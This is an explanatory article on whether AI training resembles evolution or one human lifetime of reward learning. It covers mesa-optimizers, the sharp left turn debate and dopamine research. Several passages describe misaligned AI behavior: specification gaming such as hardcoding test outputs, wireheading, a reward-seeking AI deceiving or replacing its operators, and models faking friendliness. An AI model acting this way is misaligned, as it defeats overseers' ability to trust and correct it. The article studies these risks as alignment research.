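# Human Learning from Reward During One Lifetime as an Analogy for AI Training

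## What is being compared when AI training is likened to a human lifetime?

The lifetime analogy compares the training of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to the learning that one human brain does between birth and death. The brain produces signals that strengthen some thoughts and actions and weaken others, and the result is an adult who cares about particular people, pastimes and causes. Some researchers treat this process as evidence about what goals advanced AI systems will have. Others rely on the older evolution analogy, which supports very different forecasts. It likens AI training to natural selection and the trained system to the humans that natural selection produced.

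### Learning from reward

Both comparisons developed around reinforcement learning (RL), a family of methods in which actions followed by more reward than expected become more likely. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2021) gives the example of an agent (a program that acts) that learns to play Pac-Man. The agent receives the pixels on the screen and outputs a move. Its engineers write a reward function, a rule in code that turns events in the game into a number called the reward. For example, the rule might give points for a pellet and a penalty when a ghost catches Pac-Man. The agent's moves are close to random at first. After each stretch of play, the learning algorithm adjusts the agent's weights, the many internal numbers that determine its behavior, and the moves improve over many games.

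Byrnes stresses that there are two algorithms. The policy, a learned mapping from situations to actions, plays the game, and the learning algorithm edits the policy. Many RL systems also learn a value function, an estimate of how much reward a situation or plan will bring. Suppose the value function estimates that a corridor will bring 20 points, and the agent collects 50 there. The prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected, is 30, so the learning algorithm strengthens the moves that led into the corridor. Deciding which earlier moves to strengthen is the problem of credit assignment.

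For the simplest methods that adjust a policy directly, the whole update fits on one line:

Δθ = α · (R − b) · ∇θ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights, π(a | s) for the probability of the policy taking action a in situation s, R for the reward that followed, b for the expected reward, and α for a small step size. The last term is the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely. The prediction error, R − b, determines how far they move and whether they move in that direction or the opposite one. So reward enters the formula only as a multiplier on a change to the weights. The policy need not receive the reward as an input, represent it or aim at it.

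Textbooks often describe RL as learning to maximize a reward signal. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes as TurnTrout, objected to that description in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). His example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it drops trash into a can. Each press strengthens whatever computations were running at the time, which were probably about recognizing trash, grabbing it, and carrying it to the can. Turner compares reward to a chisel that shapes the agent, which leaves open whether the finished agent cares about reward.

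### How developers train a language model

Present-day language models are trained in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict human text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) based on the text so far, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Repeating this over an enormous body of text gives the model grammar, facts, styles of reasoning, a good deal of knowledge about people, and the concept of reward, which people have written about at length. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls the product of this stage "knowledgeable but undisciplined". Developers usually follow pretraining with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of good answers to instructions.

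The other main stage is RL on graded tasks. The agent is now the language model itself, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out, and its action is the answer it writes. How the reward is computed depends on the task. According to *Aryabhata 2* (2026), software can often check a mathematical answer quickly by symbolic means, code has to be run, and for subjective tasks developers use a reward model, a separate model that scores answers according to human preferences. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), for example, the model reads a program and its input, reasons about what the program will do and predicts the output. It earns +1 if its prediction matches the true output and −1 otherwise. The grade arrives only at the end, so the model gets a single number as feedback on its entire chain of reasoning.

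Training on automatically checkable tasks became prominent only recently. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who reviews the field each year, dates its rise to September 2024, when OpenAI released its o1 models. Willison quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who described it as the major new training stage of 2025. Developers use post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, to shape a model's character as well as its skill. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes pretraining on web pages, other datasets and machine-generated text, followed by post-training meant to align the model's behavior with the values in a document called Claude's constitution.

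### Two questions about goals

Developers choose the training signal but do not write the system's goals, if it comes to have any. The debate over the two analogies is about how the signal relates to those goals. Quintin Pope, one of the main proponents of the lifetime analogy, gave a simple example of the two differing in a 2023 interview on the AXRP podcast. He said that training pushed the language model GPT-4 to reduce its prediction errors on text, but that reducing those errors is not GPT-4's goal.

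*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for. People designed the bottle cap to hold water in a bottle, but the cap itself doesn't optimize for anything. A neural network might be like the bottle cap, or training might produce a network that searches through possible plans and picks the ones that score well by some internal standard. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer and its standard the mesa-objective. Training selects the mesa-objective only through the behavior that objective produces.

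Their maze example shows why this leaves room for error. An agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and in every training maze the doors happen to be red. A rule that gave a reward of 1 for reaching anything red would have produced the same rewards. If the agent is then put in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, we cannot tell from its training record whether it will head for the doors or the red objects.

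People often confuse two questions about such a system. The first is whether it will want reward itself. Reward optimization means choosing actions to raise the reward signal for its own sake. Turner proposes testing for this by offering the system a choice between reward without the completed task and the completed task without reward. A reward optimizer reliably takes the reward. The most extreme form of reward optimization is wireheading, which means triggering one's own reward signal directly instead of obtaining the things that normally produce it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that RL has "an inherent tendency to produce the wireheading failure mode" as systems become more intelligent, a claim that Turner quotes and disputes.

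The other question is whether the system's goals will match its designers' intentions. The goal of the agent that runs to red objects does not match them, even though the agent does not pursue reward. Hubinger and colleagues divide the problem into outer alignment, which means closing the gap between the reward function and what the designers intended, and inner alignment, which means closing the gap between the mesa-objective and the reward function. A poor reward function can do harm even when the system learns from it faithfully.

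That is the usual background to specification gaming, which means scoring well on a task in a way its designer did not intend. In a later essay on models from around 2025, Turner gives the example of a model that is supposed to write a working function but instead hardcodes the correct output for each test. The model may have learned to pass tests without aiming for the reward that follows. Researchers commonly call both this behavior and reward optimization "reward hacking", a usage that Turner traces to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. He complains that the shared label led readers to take evidence of specification gaming as evidence of reward optimization. He almost made that mistake about his own earlier predictions.

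### The evolution analogy

The best-known statement of the evolution analogy is item 16 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of lethalities by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky argues that training an AI hard on an exact loss function, the rule that scores a model during training, does not create an internal representation of that function that the AI keeps pursuing in new circumstances. He cites human evolution as evidence. Natural selection worked on a single criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly an organism's success in spreading its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Humans evolved the ability to plan toward almost any goal, but hardly anyone plans toward genetic fitness.

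Contraception is the standard example. In the environments where humans evolved, sex regularly led to children, so natural selection favored people who desired sex, without instilling a desire for genetic success itself. Once reliable contraceptives existed, very many people chose to have sex without having children.

In item 15 of the list, Yudkowsky uses contraception to make a point about timing. He observes that human behavior did not stop serving genetic fitness right after people invented farming, though he puts that invention about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year expansion of modern humans. The change came late and fast, with a burst of technology unlike anything in the environment that shaped human desires. He expects the same of trained AI systems, with goals that seemed right for a long time going wrong soon after a sharp gain in ability.

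Hubinger and colleagues had put the comparison into technical vocabulary three years earlier. They call evolution the base optimizer, the process that does the searching, and human brains the mesa-optimizers it found. Their example is a person's decision not to have children. They claim much less for the analogy than Yudkowsky does. In a footnote, they call it evocative and "to some extent, an existence proof", but do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. That caution seems right, because the human species is a single case. It shows that an optimizing process can produce minds with goals other than the criterion it selected for, but not how often this happens or how large the gap tends to be.

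### The lifetime analogy

Byrnes proposed in 2021 that AI training be compared to learning within a human lifetime rather than to evolution. In his version, the human genome corresponds to the code that engineers write and then run to train the agent, and the way an adult thinks and acts corresponds to the trained agent. Evolution corresponds to the engineers, who designed the learning algorithm and the reward function before training began.

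| In AI training | Evolution analogy | Lifetime analogy |
|---|---|---|
| The process that shapes the system | Natural selection over many generations | One brain's learning between birth and death |
| The training signal | Inclusive genetic fitness | Reward signals computed by brain circuits |
| What the process changes | The genome | Connections in the brain |
| The trained system | Human beings, with brains that evolution designed | The adult who results |

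Byrnes was writing mainly about how engineers would come to build human-level AI. Pope and Turner applied the comparison to values in a 2022 series of essays, written with two colleagues and collected as *Shard Theory*. The series is named after their theory that human values are "shards", influences on decisions that past rewards have built up and that particular situations activate. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, where Turner then worked, summarizes the theory this way. Turner also answered item 16 directly. He wrote that every person who grows up with a human reward system is another known case, besides evolution, of a mind acquiring goals under an outside signal.

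Pope gives the example of a person who grew up with dogs and was fond of them. That person probably does not want a future without dogs, or one in which dogs suffer. The adult's values are about dogs, which were part of the rewarding experiences of childhood. Pope thinks this connection would hold up fairly well if the person became much more powerful, and that someone who likes dogs would be very unlikely to use great influence over the future to wipe them out. Pope makes an exception for people who recklessly alter their own minds. Yudkowsky expects nearly the reverse from sharp gains in ability.

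Judged by genetic fitness, the behavior of the couple who use contraception is a failure of training, but it is much less surprising when judged by the reward signals in their own brains. Those signals reinforced sex and companionship, among other things, and the couple still seek both. The disagreement is over whether genetic fitness or the brain's own reward is the proper counterpart of the signal that trains an AI system, not over the facts about the couple.

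The two camps are closer than they may appear on whether a trained system will want reward for its own sake. Turner himself cites evolution to argue that selecting for reward need not produce systems that pursue it, since natural selection favored genetic fitness but did not produce creatures who pursue fitness. Yudkowsky makes the same point about loss functions in item 16. In item 18, he adds that a system that did pursue a reward signal from human operators would be deadly, because it could also obtain the signal by deceiving or replacing them.

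The evolution and lifetime analogies differ on what goals a trained system will have. If the evolution analogy is the better guide, those goals may bear little relation to the training signal once circumstances change, so choosing the signal carefully gives designers little control. Under the lifetime analogy, learned goals would resemble the things that earned reward, so designers could shape them by choosing what to reward.

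That would still be far from a guarantee. A coding model rewarded for passing tests might come to care about passing tests, which is a recognizable goal but the wrong one. When Byrnes proposed the comparison, he wrote that he had no idea whether AI built along these lines would be easier or harder to make safe, and that he expected very difficult inner alignment problems either way.

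## Why do proponents compare training to a lifetime and not to evolution?

The case for the lifetime analogy began as a prediction about engineering. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes asked how people would eventually build human-level AI, and he thought many safety researchers had the wrong picture. They noticed that evolution and RL both have two layers: an outer algorithm that searches, and an inner algorithm that the search finds. They inferred that gradient descent would one day find a general intelligence, much as natural selection found the human brain. (Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network. It calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the score, then moves all the weights in the direction that improves it.)

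### Who designs the learning algorithm?

Byrnes defines the evolution analogy by three ingredients, and he doubts that human-level AI will come about in a way that has all of them:

- People write and run an outer algorithm, which searches automatically for an inner one.
- The outer algorithm does the real design work. Engineers look at the result and cannot tell how it works or why it learns anything.
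- The inner algorithm is the AI. It can answer a question without the outer algorithm running, just as people can answer hard questions without waiting for natural selection to improve their descendants.

Byrnes finds any two of these plausible together. For example, engineers often run automated searches over settings such as the learning rate, but the search only tunes a design that people wrote and understand. Human learning has no inner algorithm that could run on its own. The brain's learning rules revise a person's knowledge and habits every second, and Byrnes writes that without them the inner algorithm would be like an amnesiac.

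His own table matches the genome to the engineers' code and a lifetime of learning to training. It has no row for evolution, and he writes, "This is intelligent design, not evolution!"

Byrnes expects people to write the learning algorithm themselves, for several reasons. Engineers who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied animals and aerodynamics and tested prototypes, rather than breeding body plans over thousands of simulated generations. People also directly invented the well-known learning algorithms. Byrnes thinks this is because automated search suits programs that need little computation and are too intricate to write by hand, such as an image classifier, which can run thousands of times a second and has to capture details like the shape and coloring of trucks. A learning algorithm meets neither condition, since it may occupy a supercomputer for weeks and works by a few general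 principles.

Another reason is the time each trial would take if an automated search had to let every candidate algorithm learn about the world from scratch before scoring it. A human brain needs years for this, and Byrnes guesses that early candidates would need at least weeks or months. Over a realistic project, the search would therefore gain only dozens of bits of information, which is enough to adjust some settings but not to invent a new kind of learning. He also expects a design that nobody understands to run slowly. Programmers can make a sorting program fast because they know what it does and can use their tools to fit it to the chip, whereas a neural network that learned to sort on its own would have to do it by multiplying matrices.

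Commenters on the post challenged both points. One cited a 2021 project by Co-Reyes and colleagues, in which an automated search found temporal-difference learning, a standard method for updating estimates of future reward. Byrnes replied that the search had found one formula, which he calculated held at most 104 bits of information, for use in thousands of lines of human-written code. The researchers had also included the known method among the search's options. Another commenter expected the speed penalty to be well under tenfold for almost any useful algorithm.

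Language models are a harder case for Byrnes's argument. He granted that the evolution analogy might be acceptable if training produced a system that knew a great deal and could keep extending its knowledge with its weights frozen. He thought this unlikely, partly because the more a model knows when it starts a task, the less it gains from learning during the task. He called this probably the weakest part of that section of his argument. Since then, models have moved toward the case he doubted. GPT-3, the language model he was considering in 2021, could pick up a simple task from a few examples in its prompt, and later models reason through long problems with no change to their weights. People still write the training algorithm, as he predicted, but his claim that serious new learning requires changes to the weights now looks weaker.

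### What determines a person's values?

In 2022, Pope asked a narrower question: what does each comparison tell us about the values that training produces? His answer depends on a point about probability. Natural selection never acted on anyone's values directly. It acted on genes, which help to build a brain with a certain learning process and certain reward circuits, and that brain then learns from its surroundings. Once we know a person's learning process, reward circuitry and environment, Pope argues, the history of selection tells us nothing more about that person's values. In symbols:

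P(values | learning process, reward circuitry, environment, evolution) = P(values | learning process, reward circuitry, environment)

Statisticians say that the known facts "screen off" the earlier cause. For example, if we know which versions of the blood-type gene both parents carry, also knowing the grandparents' genes does not improve our prediction of the child's blood type.

The argument is sound, but it requires us to know the three things on the right of the bar, which neuroscientists only partly understand. Until they know more, the history of selection remains a useful clue to which rewards the brain contains. Screening off also does not establish that AI training resembles a lifetime, since engineers, too, affect a model's goals only through the code, data and rewards they choose. Pope gives five separate reasons to prefer the lifetime comparison.

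Proponents compare training to a lifetime mainly because both processes directly adjust the system that thinks. Gradient descent changes the network and lifetime learning changes the brain, whereas natural selection affects thoughts only indirectly, through the genes. The genome also has far fewer adjustable parts than the brain. Byrnes puts the genome at under one gigabyte and the neocortex, the brain's outer sheet, at more than 100 trillion synapses, though he later conceded that a count of synapses is a poor measure of stored information. Pope thinks systems with huge numbers of parameters are the best guide to other such systems.

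His next three reasons concern the quantity and quality of the evidence. Billions of people each have slightly different reward circuits and a different upbringing, but the human species evolved only once. Their lives also cover a wider range of learning conditions than a single evolutionary history. And researchers can observe and even experiment on human learning today, whereas they can only guess at the selection pressures of hundreds of thousands of years ago.

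The billions of human lives are not independent experiments, however, because nearly everyone has the same brain design. They include many different childhoods and cultures but few kinds of reward function. They can therefore provide evidence of how much upbringing changes what people value, but much less evidence of what would happen to a learner whose reward came from software that grades code. Pope accepts that human learning covers a tiny region of the space of possible minds, but replies that the evidence from evolution covers an even smaller one.

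Pope's last reason is that natural selection, however strong, could not have given people a desire for genetic fitness. Selection works only on traits that vary, and none of our ancestors could have been more inclined than others to value the idea of genetic fitness, because none of them had the idea. Turner made a similar argument about reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it and so cannot strengthen a thought that nobody has. Hubinger and colleagues had already noted in 2019 that early humans' senses gave them no hint of DNA, so a brain that aimed at fitness would have needed an innate model of DNA, which the genome would have had to specify at great length. Food and pain need no such model because people experience them directly.

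This is a good explanation of the case that Yudkowsky relies on, and it does not require that training generally produce unrelated goals. Language models also don't face this obstacle, because they learn concepts such as honesty and human welfare from text. But they learn the concepts of reward and of a grader from the same text, so they could acquire goals that developers fear as well as goals they hope for. The argument is also weaker for values that are hard to define. A reader asked Pope whether it would be easy to align AI to "doing what is right", given that professional philosophers still disagree about what that means, even though many people value it.

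Pope estimated that about 60% of his evidence on how training relates to values came from human learning, about 4% from evolution and about 36% from other sources, including economics, politics, microbial ecology and machine-learning experiments. He said he had not considered these figures very deeply. In a later note, he wrote that after learning more about deep learning, he had shifted his weights "quite a lot" toward current machine-learning results. In 2023, he added that human learning is more informative than evolution, but that this is a very low bar and human learning is not especially informative. So one of the main proponents of the lifetime analogy prefers evidence from AI systems where it exists.

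### Rival ways to draw the comparison

Some critics accept that a lifetime of learning shapes a person's values but disagree about which part of AI development corresponds to a lifetime. They say that natural selection and brain development should both be called "training". A newborn's genes carry the results of selection on its ancestors, just as a model's weights carry the results of past training into every new conversation.

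In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, the AI researcher Jacob Buckman compares training a model to evolution. He compares learning within a lifetime to what the model does with a prompt in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. He points out that, under a handful of assumptions, natural selection moves the average value of a trait in the direction that increases fitness most steeply, which makes it a slow and wasteful form of gradient descent.

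| Proposal | Counterpart of evolution | Counterpart of a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes and Pope | The engineers' design work | Training |
| Buckman | Training | The model's processing of one context |
| The research-field mapping | Competition among AI designs across the whole field | Training |

Comparing the context window to a lifetime is appealing because a model can pick up a new task from its prompt and loses what it learned when the conversation ends, much as an animal's learning dies with the animal. Byrnes objected in the comments on his 2021 post that this kind of learning is too shallow for the comparison. He wrote that people can instantly understand a "banana hat" by combining two ideas they already have, but that nobody learns linear algebra without changing synapses. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that a model could write its new knowledge to an external memory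 without changing its weights. His reply is more convincing now that models write out long chains of reasoning and build on them.

When it comes to goals, a better objection to the mapping is that gradient descent can reinforce the particular steps a model wrote on the way to an answer. Natural selection acts only on how many offspring an animal has, and cannot copy anything the animal saw or thought into their genes. A commenter on a later essay of Pope's asked whether long chains of reasoning had made the evolution analogy decent again. Another commenter cited this difference and added that a model starts each chain with everything it learned in training, including a representation of human values, while each animal has to learn about the world anew. Even if Buckman's mapping is right, a model would bring most of its goals to a conversation from its training. Comparing the lifetime to something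 other than training doesn't explain how those goals arose.

The research-field mapping is easier to combine with Byrnes's. A commenter on his post suggested adding a top row to his table that pairs genomes evolving over millions of generations with code libraries competing over thousands of days in an industry. Training is still the counterpart of a lifetime, and evolution corresponds to the process that picks the training methods. People's values differ from whatever would maximize their own reward, and also from whatever would maximize their genetic fitness. The comparison suggests that an AI's goals might likewise differ both from its reward and from what its developers were trying to build.

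Pope rejects this as an attempt to rescue the evolution analogy. Programmers choose a training method for reasons that have no counterpart in natural selection, and they can inspect a model's behavior and change the data when they dislike it. These differences are large, but the second gap does not depend on evolution, since people with foresight also write rewards that don't capture what they meant.

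### Sudden gains in ability

The evolution analogy also supports a forecast about how fast AI abilities will grow. Nate Soares of MIRI uses "sharp left turn" to mean a moment when an AI's abilities leap ahead across many fields and the methods that kept it aligned stop working. In a passage quoted in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, he predicts that "its alignment properties are revealed to be shallow" at the same time. His precedent is humanity, which went from stone tools to spacecraft very quickly by evolutionary standards and abandoned genetic fitness as a goal.

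Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepts that the human leap happened and attributes it to culture. In most species, he argues, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only genes pass to the next generation. Humans began to pass on knowledge as well. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, during which natural selection takes one step. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in culture, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as the genome.

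These figures are only illustrative. Pope treats one update in a brain as equal to one generation of selection across a population, though he suspects that the brain update accumulates more. He also overstates the contrast with other animals, since many songbirds learn their songs from older birds and young chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching adults. Still, no other species passes on nearly as much as humans do, and his explanation requires only a very large difference in rate.

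Pope doesn't expect anything similar to happen in AI. Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run. They don't run billions of steps of learning for one step of outer search and then delete the learner. He doubts that all the computing OpenAI used to tune GPT-4's design matched that of the final run, let alone exceeded it a billionfold. He also cites Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, which used 10 to 40 times as much computing on its inner loop as on its outer one. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner loop and got about the same performance.

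Yudkowsky reads contraception as a case of a system that behaved well in training and differently after deployment. Pope similarly replies that nobody trained modern people in the ancestral environment. He argues that each person learns from birth in the world of their own time, so ancient and modern humans are separate "training runs" on different data and unsurprisingly behave differently.

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that if a mind's values depend so heavily on the details of its training data and conditions, developers who keep changing both have reason to worry about the next model. Pope was baffled by the complaint and asked where else a system's alignment could come from. Both points are fair, because developers can control training but may not know which settings to choose.

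Mowshowitz's main objection was to the words "no evidence". If civilization had developed gradually over millions of years and people had consciously pursued genetic fitness, he wrote, everyone would take that as reassuring. So what actually happened must count at least somewhat the other way. Pope replied with probabilities. Let G be the hypothesis that powerful optimization tends in general to produce sharp left turns, and let E be the human one. The strength of the evidence depends on this ratio:

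P(E | G) / P(E | not G)

Soares's argument works only if P(E | not G) is close to 0. Pope thinks it is close to 1, because culture would have produced the human leap with or without any general tendency. If he is right, the ratio is about 1 and E should not change anyone's mind about G. For example, if someone is initially 50% confident in G and takes P(E | G) to be 1, their confidence rises to 53% if P(E | not G) is 0.9, and to 77% if it is 0.3. Mowshowitz is therefore right that "no evidence" is strictly too strong, but the evidence could be very weak, depending on how completely culture explains the human case.

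They also disagreed about what would follow. Pope said AI could still advance very quickly if AI systems contributed to AI research or sought out their own training data. He expected either to produce a smaller jump than culture gave humans, with more opportunity to experiment along the way. Mowshowitz considered both very similar to people working out how to teach other people, which is how Pope says the human leap occurred. He added that many fast copies of a human-level researcher could speed up progress by orders of magnitude, and that he would consider a transition lasting a few years sharp enough. Pope answered that a sharp left turn requires alignment to break as well as rapid progress. His argument removes one historical precedent for such a turn, but isn't meant to show that one cannot happen for other reasons.

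### The 2025 restatement

According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Yudkowsky and Soares again use evolution in their 2025 book, this time as a cautionary tale against the intuition that selecting for friendly responses will yield friendly AI. The economist Robin Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases their core claim as being that knowing which process produced a mind tells you little about what it will want in other circumstances, and that ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception would have been very hard to predict. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat healthily, until new technology brought Oreos and Doritos and a small mismatch became a big one.

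A common objection is that evolution is not a person and has no goals to betray. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* lists this first among the argument's internal problems, but accepts that the argument can be restated without the metaphor, with fitness as the loss function. Soares had already agreed, in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, that evolution cannot want anything. He does not think this helps the objection, because parents would still love children who gave up their genomes, whether or not evolution wanted anything.

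Pope has a stronger answer to the ice cream example. People like ice cream because their brains rewarded them for eating it, so their own learning did not fail, just as it did not fail with contraception. One critic replied that this only moves the fault to the reward function, and that developers are likely to write simple rewards instead of correct ones. That is a serious worry, but it is different from the worry that goals are unpredictable, since a designer who knew that brains rewarded sugar and fat could have predicted that people would want desserts.

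In *The Standard Analogy*, a 2024 dialogue by Zack Davis, an optimist and a pessimist about alignment debate the comparison with evolution. The optimist argues that natural selection gave very sparse feedback, so human drives depended on many accidents of the ancestral environment. Developers can supply feedback on billions of examples, which leaves far less room for strange solutions. She adds that farmers breed loyal dogs and meaty livestock without much trouble. The pessimist answers that when farmers selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop, they got aggressive birds that made their neighbors lay less. The optimist concludes that breeders must think carefully about what they select for. The pessimist expects them to be surprised again, and argues that a model trained to seem good to its overseers will seem good whatever its goals are.

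Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that training and evolution differ. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to the book, they stress the same limit on how much information the genome can carry that Pope does. Natural selection had to encode its results in about 3 billion DNA bases, or some 750 megabytes, while gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of weights directly. But they draw the opposite conclusion from Pope. They argue that the genome couldn't hold a complete guide to lying, so genes that made people genuinely friendly were a compact way to make them look friendly. Gradient descent can instill a vast number of conversational patterns, so it can produce friendly-looking behavior without the friendliness.

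They show that a difference between evolution and AI training isn't necessarily good news. But they also concede much of Pope's case, because their forecast now depends on how gradient descent works rather than on what happened to humans. Researchers can study models to see whether they would learn to imitate friendliness without caring about anyone.

### Why Byrnes still expects alignment to be hard

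Byrnes thinks part of this dispute is about the brain. In reply to CuriousApe11's question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), he wrote that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm, which then runs within a lifetime. He contrasted this view with a school that gives lifetime learning a smaller role, naming the psychologist Steven Pinker and the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, and he placed Yudkowsky and Soares closer to that school. If people's drives and concepts come largely from the genome, natural selection did much more of what training does in AI, and the evolution analogy becomes somewhat stronger.

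Although he prefers the lifetime comparison, he is not an optimist. When a reader of the 2021 post raised the danger of misaligned inner algorithms, he agreed and said he was drafting another article with the working description "Why we're doomed". He explained that the brain has its own alignment problem, between the brainstem, which computes rewards, and the neocortex, which learns from them. He considered that problem different from the one between evolution and the brain, but no easier.

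He later illustrated it with an imaginary designer called Ev, who builds humans on the African savannah 100,000 years ago and wants them to have many descendants. Ev gives them a learning algorithm and sensible rewards, such as pain for injuries and pleasure for sweet food. She tests the design, then lets it run without intervening. Her humans go on to care about astrology and tattoos, invent ice cream, explore video-game worlds from the couch and take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Ev represents the AI's programmers, and her humans develop from the rewards within their own lifetimes. The results would have surprised her even though she wrote the reward function and knew exactly what it was.

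## How does the brain learn from reward?

Byrnes's imaginary designer could leave her humans alone because she had given them a way to learn from their rewards. The leading theory of how real brains do this grew out of animal psychology and computer science. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts reward and learns when a reward is better or worse than predicted.

### Learning from prediction errors

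Suppose a monkey repeatedly sees a light and then gets a drop of juice. Let V be the value of the light, meaning how much reward the monkey expects when the light comes on. Let r be the reward that arrives, and let α be the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. After each trial, the value changes by a fraction of the prediction error:

V ← V + α(r − V)

If the juice is worth 1, the learning rate is 0.2 and the monkey expects nothing at first, the numbers run like this:

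| Trial | Expected reward | Actual reward | Prediction error | New value of the light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| 11 (no juice) | 0.89 | 0 | −0.89 | 0.71 |

The monkey learns less from the same drop of juice on each trial because it expects more juice each time. When no juice comes on trial 11, the prediction error is almost as large as it was on the first trial, but negative.

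The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule of this kind in 1972. It explains blocking, a phenomenon described in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997). A rat learns that a light predicts food. Experimenters then present the light together with a sound, and food follows as before. The rat learns nothing about the sound, because the light already predicts the food and there is no error left to learn from.

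The simple rule treats a trial as a single event and ignores the timing within it. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought into psychology in the early 1980s, covers a sequence of moments. The value at time t is all the reward the animal expects from then on:

V(t) = E[r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …]

E stands for the expected value, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An animal could check this prediction by waiting for every reward to arrive, but it would have to remember which of its earlier predictions needed correcting. TD learning avoids this by comparing each prediction with the next one:

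δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

For example, suppose there is a pause between the light and the juice, with α at 0.2 and γ at 1. On the first trial, only the juice causes an error, which raises the value of the pause to 0.20. On the second trial, the monkey's prediction jumps from 0 to 0.20 when the light ends and the pause begins. That jump counts as an error even though no juice has arrived, and it raises the value of the light to 0.04. On the third trial, the light's value reaches 0.10. After many trials, both values are close to 1 and the juice causes almost no error. But the monkey cannot tell when the next light will come, so the light, as the earliest reliable sign of the juice, now causes an error of about 1.

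### Dopamine in the monkey brain

Schultz and colleagues showed that certain midbrain cells behave this way. These cells release dopamine, a chemical that affects many other brain areas. The researchers recorded from single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys that had to touch a lever after a small light came on, and then received juice. Early in training, most of these neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer reacted to the juice. If a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped below its normal rate exactly when the juice was due. This dip came more than a second after the light, and nothing else happened in between, so the monkey's brain must have kept track of the time.

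Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons gave each of these responses. They reacted the same way to juice and a morsel of apple, but did not produce the burst after a puff of air to the hand or salt water in the mouth. The results did not fit the theory perfectly, since new objects also caused bursts the first few times they were presented.

Schultz and colleagues then simulated TD learning on a similar task, and the simulated error changed over training as the real neurons' firing did. To make this work, they gave each moment after the light its own adjustable weight. They acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how a brain might represent time in this way, and critics later emphasized this gap. A year later, in *Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward*, Hollerman and Schultz (1998) studied monkeys learning to associate pictures with juice and concluded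 that the neurons tracked the prediction error during learning as well.

Dopamine appears to affect learning by changing connections between neurons. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* describes dopamine as a teaching signal that modifies the inputs from the cortex to the striatum, a deeper brain structure essential for learning from reward.

### Switching dopamine on and off

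Recordings alone cannot establish that dopamine causes learning. Optogenetics can test this, because it lets researchers make chosen neurons sensitive to light and activate or silence them with a laser. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used it to undo blocking in rats. When they activated dopamine neurons just as an expected reward arrived, the rats learned about an added cue that they would normally ignore. In 2016, Chang and colleagues found that briefly silencing the neurons had the same effect as a disappointing reward. In 2020, Maes and colleagues tested a claim specific to TD learning, that the dopamine burst at a cue can teach an animal about an earlier cue. Silencing the neurons at the start of a cue that predicted reward prevented learning about the earlier cue.

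These experiments are good evidence that dopamine guides learning, but it is less certain what animals learn from it. Under the value rule, a burst of dopamine should increase the value of whatever preceded it. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) activated dopamine neurons in rats in three experiments and found no such increase. The rats instead learned which event followed which, whether or not the later event was a reward.

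*Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) measured dopamine release in rats that were learning to predict one neutral cue from another, and later to predict reward. The release correlated with prediction errors in both stages. So dopamine may help the brain learn how the world works as well as what is worth having. A language model learns how the world works largely during pretraining. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (Hennig, Burrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that bursts of dopamine also affect behavior directly. If so, a change in an animal's behavior after a burst does not always mean that it has learned something.

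### A range of predictions

The simple rule uses a single prediction, V, which settles at the average reward. In 2020, Will Dabney and colleagues proposed a more complex version in which different dopamine neurons use different predictions, some optimistic and some pessimistic, so that together the neurons represent the whole distribution of possible rewards.

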